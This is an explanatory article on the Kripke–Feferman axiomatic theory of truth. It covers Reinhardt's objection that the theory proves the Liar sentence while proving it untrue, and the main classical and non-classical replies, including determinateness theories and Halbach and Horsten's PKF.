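# Reinhardt's problem: a theory of truth that asserts what it calls untrue

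## Kripke's theory of truth and how its classical version proves the Liar

The Kripke–Feferman theory, or KF, is a formal theory of truth that adds axioms for a predicate meaning "is true" to the usual axioms of arithmetic. The predicate can be applied to any sentence of the theory's language, including sentences that contain the predicate itself. Saul Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) described a notion of truth on which some sentences are neither true nor false. Solomon Feferman turned this description into axioms but kept classical logic, in which "φ or not φ" holds for every sentence φ. The odd result is that KF proves certain sentences, the best known being the Liar sentence, and also proves that they are not true. William Reinhardt objected in 1986 that such theorems make the theory unsatisfactory as it stands.

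### The Liar in classical logic

The Liar is the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then it is not true, because that is what it means. If it is not true, then what it means is the case, so it is true.

Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, is rich enough to reproduce this sentence. Each sentence φ has a code number, ⌜φ⌝ is a name for that number, and T⌜φ⌝ is the formal sentence meaning that φ is true. A technique due to Kurt Gödel yields a term c that names the sentence ¬Tc ("c is not true"). This sentence is the Liar sentence, λ. Since c names λ, PA proves

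λ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝.

The obvious principle about truth, which goes back to Alfred Tarski, is the schema

T⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ, for every sentence φ.

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and so on for every other sentence. Applied to λ, this schema gives T⌜λ⌝ ↔ λ, and with the equivalence above this becomes T⌜λ⌝ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝. By the law of excluded middle, either T⌜λ⌝ or ¬T⌜λ⌝. Each implies the other, so λ is both true and not true. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains, so the theory proves everything and is useless.

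The same obstacle appears if one tries to give T a meaning directly, by picking a set E of sentences and counting T⌜φ⌝ as true when φ is in E and false otherwise. Then λ is true exactly when λ is not in E, so no choice of E makes E the set of true sentences, as the course handout *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* points out.

Tarski avoided the Liar paradox with a hierarchy of languages, each containing a truth predicate for the language below it but not for itself. Kripke objected that English has only one word "true", and that speakers often could not assign levels to their remarks even if they tried. Suppose Dean asserts that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each means to include the other's remark, so each remark would have to be at a higher level than the other. Yet the two remarks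 need not be paradoxical. If Dean has said anything else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's remark is false.

### Kripke's construction

Kripke kept a single truth predicate, T, and let it be partial. An interpretation of T consists of two disjoint sets: the extension, which contains the things T is true of, and the antiextension, which contains the things T is false of. A sentence may belong to neither, in which case the statement that it is true has no truth value either.

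Kripke needed rules for compound sentences whose parts may lack a value, and mainly used those of the logician Stephen Kleene, known as the strong Kleene rules:

- A negation ¬φ is true if φ is false, and false if φ is true.
- A conjunction is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false.
- A disjunction is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.
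- A universal sentence is true if all its instances are true, and false if at least one instance is false. An existential sentence is true if at least one instance is true, and false if all are false.

In every other case the compound has no value. If λ has no value, "0=0 or λ" is still true because 0=0 is true, but λ ∨ ¬λ has no value because neither part is true and they are not both false. Excluded middle is therefore not valid in strong Kleene logic (K3), the logic based on these rules. People often call K3 three-valued, though Kripke insisted that "undefined" is not an extra truth value.

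Kripke builds the interpretation of T in stages. At stage 0 the extension and the antiextension are both empty. One then evaluates every sentence by the Kleene rules. The true sentences form the extension at stage 1, and the false sentences, together with all objects that are not sentences, form the antiextension. Evaluating every sentence again with this new interpretation of T gives stage 2, and so on. After all the finite stages, one takes the union of the extensions and the union of the antiextensions, then continues through stages numbered by infinite ordinals.

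The sentence 0=0 does not contain T, so it is true at stage 0 and enters the extension at stage 1. The sentence T⌜0=0⌝, "it is true that 0=0", has no value at stage 0, when T is completely undefined. It becomes true at stage 1, because 0=0 is now in the extension, and enters the extension at stage 2. The sentence T⌜T⌜0=0⌝⌝ enters at stage 3, and so on. A sentence meaning that every member of this infinite series is true becomes true only after all the finite stages.

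The sentence λ amounts to the negation of T⌜λ⌝. At stage 0, T⌜λ⌝ has no value, so its negation has none either, and λ enters neither set at stage 1. T⌜λ⌝ therefore still has no value, and the same reasoning applies at every later stage. Pooling the earlier stages doesn't add λ to either set, since λ is in none of them.

The process must end. Under the Kleene rules, enlarging the two sets never changes a sentence's existing value; it can only give values to sentences that had none. So the sets never lose a member, and since the stock of sentences is limited, at some stage they stop growing. Kripke calls the result a fixed point, because evaluating the sentences again gives back the same two sets.

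The fixed point just described is the smallest of many. Others can be reached by starting with some sentences already in the extension or antiextension. The "truth-teller", a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is itself true, has no value in the smallest fixed point, but if it is put into either set at the start, it stays there. The Liar sentence λ cannot be in either set of a fixed point. If λ were in the extension, it would be true, so T⌜λ⌝ would be false and λ would be in the antiextension as well. If λ were in the antiextension, it would be false, so T⌜λ⌝ would be true and λ would be in the extension as well. Both cases are impossible because the two sets have no common members. Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence as one that, like λ, has no value in any fixed point.

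In a fixed point, φ and T⌜φ⌝ always have the same status: true, false or neither. So either can replace the other inside a longer sentence, except within quotation marks, without changing the status of the whole. This principle is usually called transparency. Hartry Field, in *The Power of Naive Truth*, calls a truth predicate that obeys it "naive". However, transparency does not make every instance of Tarski's schema true. The biconditional T⌜λ⌝ ↔ λ is neither true nor false, because the same holds of both its sides.

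### Closing off

No stage of the construction makes λ true, so a reader will want to conclude that λ is not true. But the sentence that expresses this conclusion, ¬T⌜λ⌝, has no value in the fixed point. Kripke admitted that one can state the conclusion only in a richer language, and saw in this a "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy".

Near the end of the paper, Kripke describes a modification, "closing off", that lets the language itself express the conclusion. It keeps the extension of T at a fixed point and makes T false of everything else. Sentences that were false and sentences that had no value now both count as untrue. T is now either true or false of every sentence, and the ordinary classical rules apply to all sentences.

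In the fixed point, λ is outside the extension of T, so in the closed-off model T⌜λ⌝ is false and ¬T⌜λ⌝ is true. Since λ is equivalent to ¬T⌜λ⌝, λ is also true in the closed-off model, even though T, which was supposed to mean truth, does not apply to it. T is therefore no longer transparent. Every classical model has some such mismatch, because λ is true in it exactly when λ is outside the set that interprets T.

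Kripke knew this, and did not regard the T of a closed-off model as a truth predicate for that model. T still describes truth in the fixed point from which the model came. Kripke thought that the "genuine" notion of truth for the closed-off language belongs to a further language used to talk about it.

### The axioms of KF

KF describes closed-off models with axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) traces it to two lectures Feferman gave in 1979 and 1983. Feferman published the system only in 1991, after Reinhardt and Andrea Cantini had published their own versions. Several variants are now in use, and the one here follows *Axiomatizing Kripke's Theory of Truth* (Halbach and Horsten, 2006).

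KF contains all the axioms of PA and allows proof by mathematical induction for formulas that contain T. Its remaining axioms govern truth. In these axioms, A and B stand for any sentences of the language with T; s and t stand for any terms that denote particular numbers, such as 2+3; and n stands for any number. T(A) means that A is true.

| Subject | Axioms | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic sentences of arithmetic | T(s=t) ↔ s and t have the same value; T(¬ s=t) ↔ s and t have different values | An equation is true if it is correct, and its negation is true if it is incorrect. |
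| Connectives | T(¬¬A) ↔ T(A); T(A∧B) ↔ T(A) ∧ T(B); T(¬(A∧B)) ↔ T(¬A) ∨ T(¬B); T(A∨B) ↔ T(A) ∨ T(B); T(¬(A∨B)) ↔ T(¬A) ∧ T(¬B) | The strong Kleene rules, with "A is false" written as "the negation of A is true". |
| Quantifiers | T(∀x A(x)) ↔ ∀n T(A(n)); T(¬∀x A(x)) ↔ ∃n T(¬A(n)); T(∃x A(x)) ↔ ∃n T(A(n)); T(¬∃x A(x)) ↔ ∀n T(¬A(n)) | The truth or falsity of a quantified sentence depends on its instances. |
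| Truth of truth ascriptions | T(T(A)) ↔ T(A); T(¬T(A)) ↔ T(¬A) | "A is true" is true just when A is. "A is not true" is true just when the negation of A is. |
| Cons | ¬(T(A) ∧ T(¬A)) | No sentence is true together with its negation. |

The last two provisions are that only sentences are true and that "t is not true" is true if the term t does not name a sentence.

Feferman's version lacked Cons. Some authors, including Field, call the axioms without Cons KF and the system given here KF+.

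KF omits the seemingly obvious axiom T(¬A) ↔ ¬T(A), which says that a negation is true just when the negated sentence is not, because it would bring back the paradox. Since λ is the sentence ¬Tc, the axiom would make λ true exactly when Tc is not true. But the axioms for truth ascriptions make Tc true exactly when λ is, so λ would be true exactly when it is not. KF therefore has separate clauses for negated sentences, as Kripke's rules do. Cons supplies half of the omitted axiom, the implication from T(¬A) to ¬T(A).

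Describing the fixed points directly would require a logic without excluded middle, which Feferman had reasons to avoid. He wanted to use the truth predicate in the foundations of mathematics. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, although anyone who accepts PA presumably also accepts that its theorems are true, and hence that it is consistent. One can add this commitment to PA using a truth predicate, then reflect in the same way on the enlarged theory, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feferman proposed KF to capture everything such reflection yields (the "reflective closure" of PA) with one truth predicate instead of an endless series of them. That work requires long proofs, and Field reports Feferman's repeated complaint that nobody can carry out "sustained ordinary reasoning" in the non-classical logics.

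### Proving the Liar

Let λ be the sentence ¬Tc, where c names λ. Halbach and Horsten give a short proof that λ and ¬T⌜λ⌝ are both theorems of KF.

1. Suppose T⌜λ⌝.
2. Since λ is the sentence ¬Tc, it follows that T⌜¬Tc⌝.
3. Since c names λ, the axiom for negated truth ascriptions gives T⌜¬λ⌝.
4. Lines 1 and 3 make λ true together with its negation. Cons excludes this.
5. The supposition is therefore wrong, and so ¬T⌜λ⌝.
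6. ¬T⌜λ⌝ is equivalent to λ, and so λ.

Only line 4 uses Cons. Without it, KF proves only that T⌜λ⌝ and T⌜¬λ⌝ are equivalent. Lines 1 to 3 show that T⌜λ⌝ implies T⌜¬λ⌝. For the converse, suppose T⌜¬λ⌝. The sentence ¬λ is ¬¬Tc, so the axiom for double negation gives T⌜Tc⌝, and the axiom for truth ascriptions then gives T⌜λ⌝. So λ and its negation are either both true or both untrue, and Cons rules out their both being true.

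The two theorems do not contradict each other. Deriving a contradiction would require a step from λ to T⌜λ⌝, and KF has no general principle leading from φ to T⌜φ⌝. It does prove the converse, T⌜φ⌝ → φ, for every sentence φ. For arithmetical sentences, those without T, it proves both directions.

The trouble extends beyond the Liar sentence to the laws of logic. KF's logic is classical and differs from Kripke's by including excluded middle, so KF proves λ ∨ ¬λ. But by the axiom for disjunction, λ ∨ ¬λ is true only if λ is true or ¬λ is true. KF has already proved ¬T⌜λ⌝, and since T⌜¬λ⌝ would imply T⌜λ⌝, it also proves ¬T⌜¬λ⌝. Hence KF also proves that its theorem λ ∨ ¬λ is untrue, that is, ¬T⌜λ ∨ ¬λ⌝.

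Nor are the axioms of KF safe. Cons is a universal statement: for every x, either x is not a sentence, or x and its negation are not both true. Suppose that Cons is true, in the sense of T. By the axiom for universal quantifiers, all its instances are true, including the one about λ. By the axiom for disjunction, one of two things is then true: that λ is not a sentence, or that λ and ¬λ are not both true. The former is a false statement of arithmetic about code numbers, and for arithmetical statements KF proves that truth and provable fact agree, so it drops out. That leaves T⌜¬(T⌜λ⌝ ∧ T⌜¬λ⌝)⌝. The axiom for negated conjunctions turns this into

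T⌜¬T⌜λ⌝⌝ ∨ T⌜¬T⌜¬λ⌝⌝,

and the axiom for negated truth ascriptions turns that into T⌜¬λ⌝ ∨ T⌜¬¬λ⌝. With double negation removed, the result is that ¬λ is true or λ is true. KF has refuted both. So it proves ¬T⌜Cons⌝, and it does so with the help of Cons, which was needed to show that neither λ nor ¬λ is true.

### What KF's theorems describe

These results are not alarming, because KF is meant to describe the closed-off models rather than the fixed points directly. Every theorem of KF holds in every closed-off model, a fact that Halbach and Horsten credit to Feferman and Reinhardt. KF is therefore consistent, since no contradiction holds in a classical model. The theorems λ and ¬T⌜λ⌝ hold in these models because λ lies outside the extension of T.

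The guarantee for the fixed points themselves is narrower. If KF proves T⌜φ⌝, then φ is true in every fixed point. Closing off any fixed point gives a model in which the theorem T⌜φ⌝ holds, so φ is in the extension of T. Closing off does not change that extension, so φ was already in it at the fixed point, where the members of the extension are exactly the true sentences.

A proof of φ alone carries no such guarantee, since KF proves λ, which has no value in any fixed point. Halbach and Horsten observe that most of KF's axioms about truth are also not true in any fixed point. One instance of the axiom for double negation is T⌜¬¬λ⌝ ↔ T⌜λ⌝. Neither side has a value in any fixed point, so the instance has none, and the axiom, which generalizes over all sentences, is not true there. The other axioms about connectives, those about quantifiers and truth ascriptions, and Cons are not true there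 either. By the guarantee just given, KF cannot prove any of these axioms true, although it uses them to prove the truth of other sentences. Halbach and Horsten's system PKF axiomatizes the fixed points directly, but they had to give up classical logic to do this.

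## The objection, and replies that keep classical logic

KF describes the closed-off models correctly, but this did not satisfy Reinhardt. In *Some remarks on extending and interpreting theories with a partial predicate* (1986), he took Kripke's theory to carry out Gödel's suggestion for solving the paradoxes, that a predicate might not apply meaningfully to everything. On this view, the Liar sentence lies outside the range where "true" and "false" apply, so one can neither assert nor deny it. A theory that respects the view should therefore prove neither λ nor ¬λ. Halbach and Horsten report Reinhardt's complaint that KF proves λ even though λ is untrue by KF's own standard.

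Halbach and Horsten sharpen the objection by arguing that KF refutes its own soundness, since a sound theory has only true theorems. They also deny that a theory suggests λ is untrue by leaving it undecided. Sensible theories of truth over arithmetic do not prove that the consistency statement of set theory is true, and nobody takes this as a sign that the statement is untrue. Horsten went further in *The Tarskian Turn* (2011), writing that proving sentences that are untrue by one's own account "seems a sure mark of philosophical unsoundness". *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* (2020) traces the doubt about KF to the loss of transparency, which seems to be a basic feature of truth.

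These authors are making two complaints. One is that KF misrepresents Kripke, whose fixed points give λ no value. A defender can answer that KF describes the closed-off models instead. The other is that nobody can coherently accept KF, whatever it describes. The following reconstruction makes the premises of this second complaint explicit:

1. KF proves λ and ¬T⌜λ⌝.
2. To accept a theory is to be prepared to assert its theorems.
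3. To assert a sentence is to be committed to its truth.
4. The predicate T of KF means "true".

Someone who accepts KF must assert λ, and so is committed to the truth of λ. They must also assert ¬T⌜λ⌝, which denies that λ is true. This is like saying "It is raining, but it is not true that it is raining."

### What accepting KF commits one to

The conflict is not a contradiction inside KF, which is consistent. It arises because premise 3 takes a person from λ to the truth of λ, and KF contains no such step. One can, however, write the commitment down as an axiom:

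For every sentence φ, if KF proves φ, then φ is true.

Logicians call this the global reflection principle for KF. The language of KF can express it because provability in KF can be defined in arithmetic once sentences and proofs have code numbers. Adding the principle to KF produces a contradiction. KF proves λ, and PA can prove that it does. The principle then yields T⌜λ⌝, but KF already proves ¬T⌜λ⌝.

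This matters because global reflection seems to add nothing to what someone who trusts a theory already believes. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) reports that Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai made a related demand in 2021, that a notion of truth be "trustworthy", and argued that KF fails to meet it. The sentences that KF proves true follow strong Kleene logic, and global reflection would force KF's classical logic onto them. For example, KF proves λ ∨ ¬λ, an instance of excluded middle, so reflection would make it true, but KF's other axioms make it untrue.

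A weaker principle avoids the trouble. Castaldo and Nicolai (2025), in *On Classical Determinate Truth*, credit Reinhardt with the proposal to reflect only on the sentences that KF proves true:

For every sentence φ, if KF proves T⌜φ⌝, then φ is true.

This principle holds in every closed-off model, because a sentence that KF proves true is in the extension of T at every fixed point. It does not apply to λ, since KF does not prove T⌜λ⌝, but it also does not apply to Cons or most of the other axioms about truth. So it safely describes what trusting the significant sentences, those that KF proves true, commits one to, but leaves open what asserting the axioms themselves commits one to. Someone who wants to assert KF's theorems, not merely use them, still has to reject premise 1, 3 or 4.

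### Dropping Cons

Premise 1 depends on Cons, the axiom that a sentence and its negation are never both true. Vann McGee recommends dropping Cons if the theory is meant for disquotationalists, who hold that the point of a truth predicate is the equivalence of φ and T⌜φ⌝. Without Cons, the axioms also fit interpretations on which some sentences are both true and false, so KF no longer proves λ.

The mismatch between λ and T⌜λ⌝ remains, however. PA alone proves λ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝, so in classical logic either λ holds and is not true, or λ does not hold and is true. KF without Cons proves this disjunction but neither disjunct.

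One could instead replace Cons with the opposite axiom, Comp: for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. KF without Cons proves that λ is true if and only if ¬λ is, so adding Comp makes both true. But λ means that λ is not true, so ¬λ follows from the truth of λ. KF with Comp therefore proves both T⌜λ⌝ and ¬λ. It also proves φ → T⌜φ⌝ for every φ, so it never proves a sentence that it also proves untrue, and Reinhardt's complaint in its original form no longer applies. But this is hardly an improvement, because a person who accepts the theory must call λ true while denying it.

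Dropping Cons also blocks some ordinary reasoning, as an example from Halbach (2024), *Classical Determinate Truth*, shows. Suppose Siegfried made a claim that Brünhilde denied, and everything Brünhilde said is true. We can conclude that Siegfried said something that is not true, without knowing what either of them said. The last step, from the truth of a sentence's negation to the untruth of the sentence itself, relies on Cons.

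Without Cons, one also cannot prove in general that modus ponens preserves truth. In KF, "if φ then ψ" abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ, so if the conditional is true, ¬φ is true or ψ is true. If φ is also true, Cons rules out the truth of ¬φ, so ψ is true.

Halbach and Horsten have a further reason for thinking that Cons is not the source of the problem. Suppose one tries to make the theorems of KF coincide with the sentences it proves true, by adding two rules. One allows the step from a proof of φ to T⌜φ⌝, and the other allows the step from a proof of T⌜φ⌝ to φ. The result is inconsistent even without Cons:

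1. PA's equivalence λ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝ yields both λ ∨ T⌜λ⌝ and ¬λ ∨ ¬T⌜λ⌝.
2. By the rule from φ to T⌜φ⌝, both disjunctions are true.
3. By the axiom for disjunction, the truth of λ ∨ T⌜λ⌝ gives T⌜λ⌝ ∨ T⌜T⌜λ⌝⌝. The axiom for truth ascriptions reduces this to T⌜λ⌝.
4. In the same way, the truth of ¬λ ∨ ¬T⌜λ⌝ gives T⌜¬λ⌝ ∨ T⌜¬T⌜λ⌝⌝, which reduces to T⌜¬λ⌝.
5. By the axiom for conjunction, T⌜λ ∧ ¬λ⌝.
6. By the rule from T⌜φ⌝ to φ, λ ∧ ¬λ.

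Global reflection can replace the first rule, so the derivation reaches line 5 when we add it to KF without Cons. The resulting theory proves that a contradiction is true, but does not prove the contradiction itself.

Halbach and Horsten conclude that the mismatch comes from trying to describe a partial notion of truth in classical logic. Both the partial notion and classical logic are needed to produce it, because classical logic alone does not exclude the two rules. The Friedman–Sheard theory, FS, is classical and has both rules, but it gives up the partial notion. In FS a negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not, and FS must drop the axiom that "A is true" is true just when A is. McGee showed in 1985 that FS is ω-inconsistent, meaning that for some property it proves of each number 0, 1, 2 and so on that the number has the property, and also proves that some number lacks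 it. So no interpretation of T over the ordinary natural numbers makes all the theorems of FS hold. FS is also inconsistent with its own global reflection principle, although it proves each of its theorems true one at a time.

### Asserting what is not true

Tim Maudlin's *Truth and Paradox* (2004) rejects premise 3. Maudlin holds that the Liar has no truth value, and that the statement that the Liar is not true has none either. On his view, a speaker may still properly assert that statement, because the rules for assertion are separate from truth. Maudlin does not agree with KF on every point, and Halbach and Horsten cite the book for its argument that Kripke's theory belongs in strong Kleene logic. But a defender of KF can borrow his distinction and say that λ, Cons and the other untrue theorems are all proper to assert.

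The defender must then explain what makes these sentences proper to assert. The obvious answer is that they hold in the closed-off models. Proper assertion would then fill much of the role usually given to truth. The standard for a theory would be "everything this theory proves may properly be asserted" instead of "everything this theory proves is true".

This reply also faces its own version of the Liar, which Maudlin discusses. Take a sentence π equivalent to "nobody may properly assert π". If the rules permit asserting π, they permit asserting a falsehood. If they forbid it, they forbid asserting a sentence that states the facts correctly. Maudlin responds that no rules for assertion can satisfy every ideal one might have for them. This is easier to accept about rules than about truth, since people make rules and can put up with imperfect ones. But the reply still leaves speakers unable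 to use "true" to endorse claims without repeating them, which is what makes the word useful in discussing theories.

### Reading T as something other than truth in general

Premise 4 looks more vulnerable, since Kripke denied that T is a truth predicate for the closed-off model. Feferman remarked in 2012 that the T of KF expresses grounded truth. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value in the smallest fixed point. On Feferman's reading, λ means that λ is not a grounded truth, which is correct. KF proves both λ and that λ is not a grounded truth, but these are the same claim.

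The axioms allow this reading but do not require it. Halbach and Horsten note that Feferman's main example of a model comes from the smallest fixed point, but no axiom excludes other fixed points. The truth-teller, for instance, is ungrounded, but KF cannot prove that it is untrue, because it is in the extension of T in some closed-off models.

Čulina (2023), in *How to Conquer the Liar and Enthrone the Logical Concept of Truth*, quotes Horsten's criticism of KF and calls it erroneous. Čulina prefers a different fixed point, the largest one that never gives a sentence a value opposite to its value in another fixed point, but the argument about KF does not depend on this choice. Čulina distinguishes two valuations of the same sentences: the primary valuation, which is the fixed point, where λ has no value, and the final valuation, which is the closed-off model, where λ is true and T means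 truth in the primary valuation.

According to Čulina, KF's theorems are truths of the final valuation about the primary valuation. On this reading, the theorems λ and ¬T⌜λ⌝ do not conflict, because λ is true in the final valuation but not in the primary one.

This does answer the charge of incoherence, because someone who asserts λ is committed to its truth in the final valuation, and KF's theorem ¬T⌜λ⌝ denies only its truth in the primary one. But T then does not express the sense in which KF's own theorems are true. Grounded truth is not that sense either, since the theorems λ and Cons are not grounded truths. Čulina accepts this consequence and treats truth in the final valuation as the concept that other sciences apply to their statements, to be discussed in a metalanguage, a separate language for talking about the first. Čulina's subject is a narrower "logical" concept of truth, concerned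 with how sentences about truth depend on other sentences.

A formal theory that Castaldo and Nicolai use for comparison shows what the metalanguage would look like. It adds to KF a second, Tarski-style truth predicate that covers all sentences of KF's language but none containing the new predicate. A negation is true in the new sense exactly when the negated sentence is not. The theory proves that λ is true in the new sense but not in the old one, and that all theorems of KF are true in the new sense. So the commitment to the truth of KF's theorems, which is inconsistent with KF when expressed with T, causes no inconsistency when expressed with the new predicate.

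This reply leads to a hierarchy of truth predicates. Applying the new predicate to sentences that contain it would produce a new Liar paradox, so saying that the enlarged theory's theorems are true requires a third predicate, and so on. The hierarchy may be tolerable for Kripke's purposes, but it is awkward for Feferman, who designed KF to avoid one. The enlarged theory also has greater proof-theoretic strength than KF, which means it proves more mathematics. So someone who accepts KF on these terms and then says that its theorems are true is committed to something that KF does not capture.

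### Adding a notion of determinateness

Other classical theories try to keep one truth predicate and to say where it can be trusted. They use a predicate D, "is determinate", and accept Tarski's schema only for determinate sentences:

D⌜φ⌝ → (T⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ).

Feferman proposed such a theory, DT, in 2008. Following Bertrand Russell, Feferman held that "every predicate has a domain of significance", and that the domain of "true" consists of the sentences with a definite truth value. A determinate sentence is accordingly one that is true or false. Reinhardt's complaint still applies, because DT proves both λ and that λ is not true. If λ were determinate, T⌜λ⌝ would be equivalent to λ, which is impossible. So λ is not determinate and therefore not true, and from this λ follows. DT does explain the mismatch, since λ is outside the domain of "true".

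Some form of the problem affects every theory with the restricted schema, however it treats D. Reinhardt found this, and Andrew Bacon took it up in 2015. Let γ be a sentence equivalent to "γ is not determinate or γ is not true". Suppose γ is determinate, so that γ and T⌜γ⌝ are equivalent. If γ holds, it is both determinate and true, which contradicts γ. If γ does not hold, it is both determinate and true, so it does hold. Both cases are contradictory, so the theory proves that γ is not determinate. Since γ follows from this, the theory also proves γ.

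Whether this is a defect depends on what D means. Kentaro Fujimoto and Volker Halbach designed their theory CD, short for "classical determinate truth", so that being indeterminate does not imply being untrue. Their truth predicate obeys the classical rules for all sentences, determinate or not. These rules include the axiom that KF had to omit, which says that a negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not. To avoid the paradox, they apply another principle, that "φ is true" is true exactly when φ is, only to determinate φ. Halbach reads D as "open to semantic ascent", meaning that for determinate sentences one may pass from φ to T⌜φ⌝ in order to generalize. On this reading, an indeterminate sentence can be meaningful and provable.

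CD removes two parts of the original defect. It proves neither λ nor ¬λ, and it proves that all laws of classical logic are true, including λ ∨ ¬λ. Even γ is less of a problem in a slightly stronger version, CD+, which adds that "φ is determinate" is true only if φ is determinate. Since γ is not determinate, "γ is determinate" is not true. By the classical rules, the conjunction "γ is determinate and γ is true" is then not true either, so its negation is true. That negation is equivalent to γ, so CD+ proves γ and also proves that γ is indeterminate and true.

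CD still proves λ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝, so λ and T⌜λ⌝ differ in truth value, although CD does not settle which of them holds. CD also cannot prove that its axiom about negation is true, but it does prove that this axiom is indeterminate.

Halbach argues that a gap of this second kind is unavoidable. Suppose that finitely many axioms, with conjunction S, prove that truth obeys classical logic, that 0=1 is not true, and that S is true. Then S would prove that everything it implies is true, and hence that it does not imply 0=1. S would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if S is consistent. This justifies a theory's failure to prove its axioms true, but it does not justify KF's proving that Cons is untrue.

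Castaldo and Nicolai object that truth in CD behaves irregularly when it is applied twice. For example, CD+ cannot prove that, for every sentence φ, "φ is true" is itself true if and only if "¬¬φ is true" is. They keep the axioms of CD+ but define a sentence as determinate if it is true that it is true or true that it is false. In the standard models of their theory, T applies to exactly the sentences that hold in a closed-off model of KF. Their T thus expresses what Čulina left to the metalanguage, while two T's in a row express truth in the fixed point.

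But the definition brings back a mismatch that CD had left undecided. As before, λ is not determinate, so by the definition, "λ is true" is not true. The negation axiom then makes "λ is not true" true, which is equivalent to λ. So the theory proves T⌜λ⌝, and therefore ¬λ. By the same axiom, it also proves that ¬λ is not true, so Reinhardt's complaint now applies to ¬λ instead of λ.

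## Reinhardt's own answer: using the theory as an instrument

Reinhardt proposes keeping the axioms of KF but restricting which of its theorems one asserts. One asserts φ only if KF proves T⌜φ⌝, that is, only if φ is a significant sentence. One may use other theorems, such as λ, Cons and λ ∨ ¬λ, as steps in a calculation that leads to a significant sentence, but one does not assert them. This avoids the objection, which assumed that whoever accepts KF must be prepared to assert all its theorems. It also removes the mismatch between φ and T⌜φ⌝ from what one asserts, because the axiom for truth ascriptions makes φ significant exactly when T⌜φ⌝ is.

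### The analogy with Hilbert

Reinhardt took the idea from David Hilbert's program in the foundations of mathematics. Hilbert held that only finitary mathematics, roughly concrete reasoning about numbers and strings of symbols, has content. He treated the mathematics of infinite sets as a formal exercise and hoped to justify it by proving, with finitary methods, that it never leads to a contradiction. Most logicians think Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ended this hope. The theorem shows that a consistent theory that includes arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency, so finitary mathematics can hardly prove the consistency of much stronger theories.

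In Reinhardt's version, the significant sentences take the place of finitary mathematics and the rest of KF takes the place of the infinite. His aim, as quoted by Halbach and Horsten, is to justify using the rest of KF "entirely within the framework of significant sentences". Reinhardt thought this had a better chance than Hilbert's program because the significant sentences include statements about truth, while Hilbert's finitary part was very restricted. Halbach and Horsten note that finitary statements can be recognized by their form, whereas significant and nonsignificant sentences belong to the same language.

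Every significant sentence is true in every fixed point, but this fact does not give Reinhardt the justification he wanted for using KF as an instrument. Its proof uses classical reasoning about closed-off models, so someone who asserts only significant sentences would have to use other sentences to give it. Reinhardt wanted a justification that uses only significant sentences, and in *Remarks on significance and meaningful applicability* (1985) he asked two questions whose answers would help to provide one.

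The first is the dispensability question. If KF proves T⌜φ⌝, is there a KF proof of φ, written as a list of sentences ending in φ, in which every line is significant? Halbach and Horsten call this question "Reinhardt's Problem", and the technical literature has kept that name for it, not for the objection that KF proves untrue sentences.

Reinhardt also asked for a natural axiomatization of the significant sentences, "formulated entirely within the domain of significant sentences", and for a similar account of which significant sentences follow from which. Halbach and Horsten call this request "Reinhardt's Challenge". The word "natural" matters because a general method due to William Craig produces axioms for any set of sentences that a computer could list, including this one, but those axioms are artificial. One would choose them only because KF had already supplied the theorems. Halbach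 and Horsten compare this to defining arithmetic as whatever set theory proves about numbers.

### Why significant sentences are not enough

Halbach and Horsten answered no to the dispensability question. Their argument starts from the fact that most of KF's truth axioms are not significant. If every line of a proof must be significant, the only axioms mentioning T that the proof can use are therefore those about equations, the axiom that only sentences are true, and some instances of induction.

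These remaining axioms constrain T so little that it could mean something much simpler than truth. Replacing T throughout the proof with "is a correct equation or the negation of an incorrect one", which PA can define, turns every axiom in the proof into a theorem of PA. An arithmetical last line does not contain T, so the replacement leaves it unchanged. Hence PA already proves any arithmetical sentence that has a KF proof with only significant lines.

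KF proves more arithmetic than this. It proves that all axioms of PA are true and that the rules of logic preserve truth among arithmetical sentences. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA is true. Since 0=1 is not true, PA does not prove it, so PA is consistent. The consistency of PA is an arithmetical statement, so KF also proves that it is true, which makes it significant. But PA cannot prove it, so it has no KF proof with only significant lines.

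A simpler example is the sentence ∀x(x=x), "everything is identical with itself". Both it and the statement that it is true are significant, but no proof with only significant lines proves that ∀x(x=x) is true. Under the replacement described above, that statement would become the claim that ∀x(x=x) is an equation or a negated equation, which is false. The example also works for the version of KF that allows induction only for formulas without T, which proves no more arithmetic than PA, so the negative answer does not depend on KF's mathematical strength. A list of significant sentences cannot express the rule that a universal sentence is true if all its instances are, because that rule is not significant when written as a single sentence.

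### PKF

K3, which lacks excluded middle, has no logical truths but many valid inferences. For example, λ → λ abbreviates ¬λ ∨ λ and has no truth value in a fixed point, but one can still infer λ from λ. Halbach and Horsten therefore formulated PKF, their direct axiomatization of Kripke's theory, in terms of inferences.

PKF derives sequents, expressions of the form Γ ⇒ Δ, where Γ and Δ are finite sets of formulas. A sequent is correct for a fixed point if it meets two conditions:

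- If all sentences in Γ are true, at least one sentence in Δ is true.
- If all sentences in Δ are false, at least one sentence in Γ is false.

The arrow is not a connective and cannot occur inside a sentence. Proving a single sentence φ means deriving ⇒ φ, with nothing on the left.

The truth rules of PKF resemble KF's axioms, split into two directions. From "A is true and B is true" one may infer "A∧B is true", and the reverse. From T(A) one may infer T(T(A)), and the reverse. For negation, PKF has the pair

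¬T(A) ⇒ T(¬A) and T(¬A) ⇒ ¬T(A).

This is the principle that had to be left out of KF. It is harmless in PKF because deriving a contradiction would require the assumption that λ is either true or not true, which PKF lacks. Halbach and Horsten can also derive the rules for negated conjunctions, disjunctions and quantifiers from it instead of adding them as axioms.

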